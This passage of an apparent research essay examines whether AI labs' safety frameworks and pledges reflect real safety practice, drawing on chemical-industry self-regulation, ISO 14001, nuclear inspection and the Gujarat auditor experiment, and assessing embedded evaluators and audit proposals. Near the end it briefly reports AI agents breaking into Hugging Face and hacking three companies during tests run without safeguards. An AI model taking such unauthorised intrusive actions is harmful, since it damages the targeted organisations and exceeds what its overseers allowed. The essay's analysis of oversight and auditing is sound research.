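Amodei names neither X nor any company that adopted it, so outsiders can't check the story. Candidates can cite only what they could see from outside, and a rival can satisfy the next candidate by publishing something similar. Mowshowitz adds that people who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may cite X even if it didn't sway them, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

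If rivals copy only the published description of a safety practice, the lab that introduced it can have a reason to cut back to a description too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the practice costs a lab 5 a year and attracts recruits worth 8. If every rival adopts the practice, the first lab loses its recruiting advantage, but everyone pays 5 and nobody falls behind. If the rivals only publish a description of it, at a cost of 1, the first lab loses the same advantage and pays 4 a year more than they do.

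### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-documented test of the argument. Holden Karnofsky argued for their if-then rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He saw voluntary rules as a trial run for regulation, because labs would find out which tests and safeguards were practical before governments required them. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could accept the same rule, since it would demand little beyond testing until a model came close to the rule's threshold. He also thought such rules could create a race to the top, because labs would have to compete at developing safeguards if they could release powerful models only with strong ones.

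Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to have frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four later signatories and twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, so eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a figure of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

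Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. The dates roughly fit, but they don't show that the labs copied Anthropic. METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, and Karnofsky was privately encouraging companies to adopt it, so the labs may have been listening to the same advisers.

Pressure from governments probably mattered too. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic and in the same month as the Seoul deadline. If the pressure had come mainly from recruits or customers, the dates would probably have been more spread out. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, since governments can more easily ask for a document that a leading company has already produced.

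Karnofsky's hope for a trial run has largely come true. California, New York and the EU have drawn on the voluntary frameworks to write their rules, according to GovAI. Rules can reach companies that don't care what recruits think. This matters because competition can push labs to fix faults that annoy customers, but safety requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a LessWrong post, calls this the adoption problem. Suppose five labs each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 4.9%. If four of them cut their risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 1.8%, with more than half of that coming from the lab that changed nothing.

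### How much of the content spread

The frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the same if-then structure, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), but the first versions differed. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic and OpenAI specified which safeguards each level of danger required. OpenAI, for example, would deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind listed danger levels and possible safeguards but would match them case by case, and said it intended to specify the matches in a later version. It had copied most of the structure but not the link between danger levels and required safeguards, which makes an if-then rule binding.

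xAI has copied even less of the content. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nothing in its procedures that connected crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The typical framework also scored only about half as well as Anthropic's in Stelling and colleagues' ratings.

Some actual safety work may have spread too. Anthropic says that other companies have built classifiers like its own to block help with biological weapons. A classifier is much better evidence of safety work than a policy, because outsiders can test it by attacking it. But Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit, and labs whose models became dangerous around the same time might have built similar defences anyway.

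OpenAI has also overtaken Anthropic in one domain of the Future of Life Institute's index, Risk Assessment, with a broader set of tests and a wider range of outside testers. A race to the top should lead followers to improve on the leader's practice in this way.

Even faithful copying wouldn't be enough if the original practices were inadequate. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, examines frameworks from five labs, including Anthropic. It argues that none sets out an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and that all fall short of the risk assessment expected in mature industries. Mowshowitz similarly considers the "top" in Anthropic's "race to the top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks leading other labs there isn't worth speeding up AI development.

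### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Labs have also adopted similar ways to relax their rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared the risk from their own models with that from rivals' models. Such a comparison could let a lab lower its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

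| Lab | Date | What the framework said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
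| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critically dangerous only if it "uniquely" enables a threat |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to what other available tools can do |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include rival models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones |

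Google DeepMind removed its sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower one about security. OpenAI attached conditions, promising to announce any change, stay more protective than the rival, and make no change that meaningfully increased the overall risk.

The argument for these clauses is reasonable for deliberate misuse but doesn't work for accidents. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a lab that keeps strict safeguards on its own model may prevent very little harm while losing customers. Accidents, however, usually increase with the number of users. Suppose a rival's model gives dangerous medical advice to 20 of every million users and has 10 million users, while a larger lab's model does so to 1 in a million and has 500 million. Together they endanger 700 people. If the larger lab relaxes its safeguards until the rate is 19 in a million, its model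 is still safer per user than the rival's, but the total rises to 9,700.

A lab also has to judge what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold when it released the model with stronger safeguards. It would have known far less about a competitor's model. A lab could err in either direction, but only errors in one direction would save it money, so it might check for those less carefully.

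Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. One careless release could lead several labs to lower their safeguards at once, or each lab could accept a series of small increases in risk that add up. Either could happen without any lab deliberately abandoning safety first.

Anthropic's broader clause appeared four months before four other companies' clauses and six months before OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic look like a leader here too. But if similar timing is weak evidence that rivals copied its framework, it is also weak evidence that they copied its exception, because all the companies were worried about the same competition.

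Anthropic's exception also means that its promise to pause was never unconditional. GovAI notes that the exception was in a footnote, that many people took the promise to be binding, and that Anthropic didn't correct them. Before its February 2026 rewrite, the company planned to start with strong future safeguards and might lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

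GovAI feared that other labs would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The rewrite can't have caused all of this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had introduced such clauses a year earlier.

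The rewrite did add one promise that fits the race to the top. In its current policy, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and the cost is comparable, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The promise also depends on Anthropic knowing what its rivals do, so it wouldn't apply to excellent safeguards that a rival kept secret.

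### Calls to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the option within days, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that every such call depended on several companies and countries, including China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company had offered to pause first, or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

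On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

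More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to an early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Safety may matter more to Anthropic's staff, but they were also agreeing in public with their chief executive. OpenAI's employees weren't defying their company either, since Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

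The letter's careful wording helped it attract signatures but made each one less informative, because people could sign whether they wanted to stop soon or merely to have the option. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. They may have feared consequences for signing, but they avoided them by withholding their names. Jacob Coxon signed by name, and his resignation from Anthropic in September was a signal that required far more sacrifice.

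On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. By comparison, Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's.

Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second needs companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and the third needs countries such as China to take part. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Comparing what the evaluators at each lab are allowed to see would be a good test of the race to the top.

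### What a conditional offer reveals

An offer to slow down if others do can be the sensible way out of a race. Suppose two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. In this prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. But if one lab makes a binding promise to do whatever the other does, the other gets 3 by slowing down and 1 by racing, so it should slow down. If the first lab instead slowed down unconditionally, its rival could race and get 4.

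The promise to slow down has to be binding, and each lab has to be able to check on the other, so it makes sense for labs to ask for verification tools first. They may also need the government's help, since Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. That explains why labs can't simply agree among themselves to limit their pace, though it doesn't stop any of them from slowing down alone.

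A lab can benefit from making the same offer even if it doesn't want it accepted. Suppose a lab would get only 0.5 from a joint slowdown, compared with 1 from racing, but that making the offer improves its reputation by 0.2. If the others refuse, it gains 0.2 and goes on racing. If they accept, it gets 0.7, which is 0.3 less than from racing without making the offer. The offer is worth making whenever the chance of acceptance is below 40%. The chance could easily be that low for an offer that depends on agreement between the United States and China, so sincere and insincere labs may well make the same one.

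David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point more rudely when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. A limit that applied to everyone might help the leader stay ahead. But that can't fully explain the September statements, because companies trailing Anthropic endorsed the idea too.

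A lab can make its offer more credible by making acceptance more likely, such as by paying for verification research or stating exactly what would make it stop. It can also take a smaller step first. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down without China's agreement as long as they don't use up their lead, so other steps don't have to wait for that agreement. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which could be a costly step, though companies postpone listings for many reasons. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model, announced in November before any agreement with its rivals, is a more direct answer to Sacks. The answer would be stronger if Anthropic kept waiting after a rival had used the time to overtake it.

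## What happened in other industries where good conduct was easier to claim than to check?

Sociologists wrote about organisations that adopt the form of a practice without its substance long before AI labs existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that many formal structures exist because society expects a respectable organisation to have them. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive. But these structures may not suit its daily work, so it keeps them while doing the work differently. This lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice is called decoupling.

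Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Meyer and Rowan write that such organisations replace inspection with "a logic of confidence and good faith". For example, an AI lab's framework might require a risk committee, which meets before every launch and approves a well-written summary but never asks for the raw test results. The people who wrote the summary assume the committee would have asked if anything were wrong, and the committee assumes they would have mentioned it. The gap between displayed and actual practice can last for years because nobody is looking for it.

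The theory explains how decoupling can persist but not how common it is. To find that out, researchers have to measure both what organisations claim and what they do. They have done this most thoroughly for the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. So a code can be a sign of a dangerous industry as well as a careful one.

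Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, looked a lot like today's AI safety frameworks. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The industry's association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for falling short.

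King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

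Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. So were companies in dirtier branches of the industry, perhaps because they had more to fear from accidents and lawsuits and wanted the protection of its respectability. Large and well-known companies also joined more often. A firm like DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that membership was worthwhile even if other firms did nothing.

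Membership had a correlation of 0.08 with emitting more than expected. If membership counts as display and relative cleanliness as substance, then r, the correlation between display and substance, was about −0.08 in this industry, far below the break-even point of 0.5 in the worked example. This doesn't show that the dirtier companies grew faster, because King and Lenox didn't study whether customers or investors rewarded membership.

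Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, by about 6% of a standard deviation per year. The difference was statistically significant, but not once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the period, so it may have missed a real effect. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

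Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, the annual decline in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points for non-members, but only about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined. Lenox told his university's student newspaper that the industry's progress was mainly due to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

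The members may have looked dirtier than other companies because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also acknowledge that their models explain only a small part of the variation in companies' progress.

King and Lenox describe one way a shared code could do harm even if nobody joined in bad faith. Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A code makes companies look alike, and King and Lenox compare it to a "smoke screen". AI safety frameworks could have the same effect as they become more similar, though they still differ enough for careful readers to rank them.

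### More pollution but fewer accidents

Later work with more data found worse results for pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from that of existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used, among other things, the characteristics of a company's other plants, which might influence its decision to join but not pollution at the plant being studied. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

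The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% of the accident rate without membership that the first estimate implies. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest that the programme made plants safer.

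The difference may come from who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, so managers have good reason to use advice that helps prevent one. Legal pollution mostly harms other people. If this is right, a voluntary programme works best where companies already want the result and mainly need to learn how to get it.

### Outside auditors arrive

The chemical association changed the programme in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft, describes the new rules. From 2005, accredited outside auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and facilities. Every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007 and then renew its certificate every three years.

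Critics had asked for this remedy. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King wrote, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

The audits made no measurable difference, however. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, though accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

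The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, not that its emissions were low, so a plant could pass with a well-run system and unambitious goals. The programme may also have had little left to achieve. The 2013 draft reports that by 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. The same may be happening to AI labs' voluntary frameworks, as governments turn parts of them into law.

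### ISO 14001

A rival standard, ISO 14001, has a better record. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched it in 1996 to set out how organisations should manage their effect on the environment. Like the later version of Responsible Care, it requires a management system and sets no limits on emissions. A facility may declare that it complies, but ISO strongly encourages it to hire an outside auditor.

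Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after Potoski and Prakash allowed for the facilities' earlier records and the possibility that cleaner ones were more likely to seek certification. The "weak sword" of the title is the standard's weak monitoring and penalties.

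A companion study, Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, gives a clearer idea of the size of the benefit, though for legal compliance rather than emissions. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 that each of 3,709 facilities spent in breach of air pollution rules. The average was about 2.7 months out of 24. They estimated that certification reduced this by 1.8 months, but only 151 of the facilities were certified, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about a week to nearly three and a half months.

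Potoski and Prakash suggest that the standard worked because its reputation was worth the expense. Setting up a system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. In return, a facility gained standing with people who mattered to it. All nine environmental regulators they interviewed recognised the standard as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard" of its kind. The interviews can't show how much this standing influenced companies, but the explanation fits signalling theory.

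Other research is mixed. Vidovic and her co-authors' draft cites a 2005 study by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions, and a 2006 study by Michael Toffel whose findings matched Potoski and Prakash's. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) found promising results for large American makers of transport equipment.

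Results may vary because a certificate can cover very different practices. Boiral (2007) visited nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found a gap between what managers said about the standard and what people did. The organisations had adapted the standard to their own aims, and managers believed myths about how well the system worked. *Institutionalized Organizations* would predict this gap, but nine cases can't show how widespread it is. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms during the country's economic crisis, cites several other studies in which companies adopted the standard symbolically and kept it separate from their business. It argues that outside pressure affects how seriously a company takes the standard, but that more pressure may not always help.

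### Signing a statement

Signing a public statement is much easier than passing an audit. In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, declared that companies should serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies whose leaders signed the statement violated environmental and labour rules more often than others in the same industries, and paid more in penalties. As with Responsible Care, companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from a better image. The comparison doesn't show that signing made companies behave worse.

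Investors who sign the Principles for Responsible Investment promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) compared the ESG scores of the shares that signatories and other institutions owned. Outside the United States, signatories held shares with better scores. American signatories did no better than other American institutions, and the signatories that had joined late or had recently earned poor returns did worse. Companies' scores also did not improve after American signatories invested in them.

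The same pledge was therefore informative in only some countries. Gibson Brandon and colleagues attribute the American result partly to commercial motives and partly to uncertainty about whether the law allows fund managers to put such goals ahead of returns. But their measure of conduct is weaker than the pollution data, because rating agencies base ESG scores partly on what companies disclose. An investor could raise its portfolio's score by buying shares in companies that write better reports.

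### What the better programmes had in common

Trade associations have sometimes been stricter than the chemical industry was in the 1990s. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes Lenox and Nash's comparison of four programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox treats expulsion as a speculative explanation for the difference, and four programmes are too few to rule out others. The comparison also doesn't show whether firms improved after joining.

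King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry. American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed INPO. INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

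| Programme | Who checks | What a careless member risks | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Embarrassment among its peers | More pollution or no benefit, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Its certificate, and perhaps its membership | No detectable change in emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors | Its certificate, which regulators respect | Lower emissions and fewer violations in some studies, no benefit in others |
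| INPO | The industry's own institute | A shutdown by the government | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgement |

Outside auditing can't explain why some programs succeeded and others failed. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and companies could pass a combined audit for both, yet the studies of Responsible Care found no benefit. INPO did well with inspectors from its own industry. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that the auditor's incentives matter too.

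The results fit better with how much a member stood to lose. The nuclear operators could lose a plant, and firms in the stricter trade associations could lose their membership. ISO 14001 fits less well because its formal penalties were weak, but its certificate may have been valuable enough that the prospect of losing it acted as a penalty. Or Potoski and Prakash may not have fully corrected for differences between facilities that volunteer for an audit and those that don't. Responsible Care, by contrast, required certification of every member, including those that would never have chosen it.

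### How far the comparison holds for AI

Researchers could study Responsible Care only because the government made factories report their toxic releases. King and Lenox chose emissions as their measure partly because accidents were too rare to judge a company by, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI labs publish no comparable figures. Even if they did, researchers would need about 1,250 companies to reliably detect a correlation as weak as the one between membership and pollution, and only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks.

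Responsible Care's results for pollution and accidents were opposite, so the chemical data gives no reason to think that one kind of harm is a reliable guide to the other. Anyone who judged the program only by pollution, which was easier to count, would have concluded that it was useless or worse and missed its apparent success in preventing accidents. With AI, people could make the opposite mistake and conclude that safety was improving if everyday failures became rarer while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

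Chemical companies in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to join Responsible Care, and AI has a similar pattern. The labs with the most detailed safety frameworks tend to be those building the most powerful models, while a small company with a harmless product doesn't need one. Comparing all AI companies would therefore make safety frameworks look like a sign of danger. It would be fairer to compare labs whose models have similar abilities, as King and Lenox compared facilities of similar size in the same branch, but that would leave even fewer labs to study.

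In other ways, AI labs find it harder to avoid scrutiny. Industry polls found that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless firm could avoid being judged more harshly than the rest. Journalists, watchdog groups and rivals follow each leading AI lab by name, and they noticed when xAI released a model without the card it had promised. This should make a broken public promise more damaging to a lab than it was to one of 1,500 chemical firms. This attention helps much less with conduct inside the lab, which outsiders seldom see.

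An industry's own rules can also be easier to sustain when it has few members. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that in a small group, one member may value the shared benefit enough to contribute more than its share. A leading AI lab could be in that position if an accident at any lab would lead to strict laws for all of them.

The nuclear industry is the closest comparison in that it had few companies and they feared a rare disaster. But regulation protected nuclear operators from much of the competition that AI labs face, so an operator that spent an extra month on safety didn't lose its customers to a faster rival. Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could act on what the industry's own institute found. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, so an association of AI labs might be able to do little more than expel a careless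 member unless a government agency had the power to step in.

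## Which outside checks could keep display and substance together?

When the chemical industry brought outside auditors into Responsible Care, researchers could detect no improvement in emissions or accidents, so an outside check is not enough by itself. A useful check makes actual safety work easier for outsiders to observe or increases the penalty for faking it, and is hard for the lab to steer by choosing the inspector, writing the standard or editing the result. In the earlier example, a lab that faked its framework had a probability p of exposure and lost 40 if exposed. Easier observation raises p and heavier penalties raise the 40, but a lab that can steer the check can lower both.

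### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

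Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement, and the rest, chosen at random, got the new one, which had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
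3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false reading of this kind. Pollution at the plants they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

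Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Rechecking a fifth of the readings was enough to make cheating risky. If an auditor falsified 29% of 40 readings, engineers who repeated eight of them would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one false reading.

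Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee does little good if a plant can secretly pay the auditor more, and rechecks are weaker if plants can still hire auditors known to be lenient. The regulator's power to punish plants probably mattered too. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once, so an honest report could harm a plant.

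Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against fixed limits, which is much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. But AI evaluations are easier to repeat, because a lab can keep an exact copy of a model and a second evaluator can run the same tests on it. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The most ambitious outside check on an AI lab so far began at Anthropic in October 2026. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like" and says METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

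Evaluators inside a lab can see things that no test of a public product would reveal. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that labs' published evaluations may not reflect how they actually use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies. An evaluator inside either lab could have asked about the missing protections beforehand.

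On the test of steering, though, Anthropic's arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Evaluators at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays them | The plant | A central pool | Anthropic pays Accenture, and donors fund METR |
| Who repeats their work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | Nobody has a standing duty to |
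| Who can remove findings | The auditor answers to the plant | Nobody | Anthropic can require some redactions |

Anthropic admits part of the problem. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue. But the team doing the evaluating would know that this money could be most of its income.

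METR doesn't have that conflict, because it takes no payment from labs for its work, but it has others. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly says no, arguing that METR is also too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

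The objection about social ties is reasonable, but those ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR's access is most at risk when METR finds something that Anthropic badly wants to keep quiet. If Anthropic ended the arrangement then, outsiders would at least notice, which gives Anthropic some reason not to.

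Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that pledge by choosing a lenient one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

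### A plan for an auditing profession

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to push for outside audits. Its founding idea, according to Fortune (2026), is that AI companies should not be allowed to grade their own work. AVERI raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, some of it from AI company employees who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried".

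In a plan published that month, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much they would prove. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the lab. Nobody can yet do a level 3 or 4 audit, partly because the technical methods don't exist.

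Several parts of the plan resemble the Gujarat reforms. Standard contracts would stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between labs and audit firms. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and that threat would serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's rechecks. The plan doesn't settle how auditors should be paid, but it calls for urgent work on ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

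AI systems can also change within days, a problem Gujarat didn't have, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise a lab could keep displaying a good audit of a system it had since replaced.

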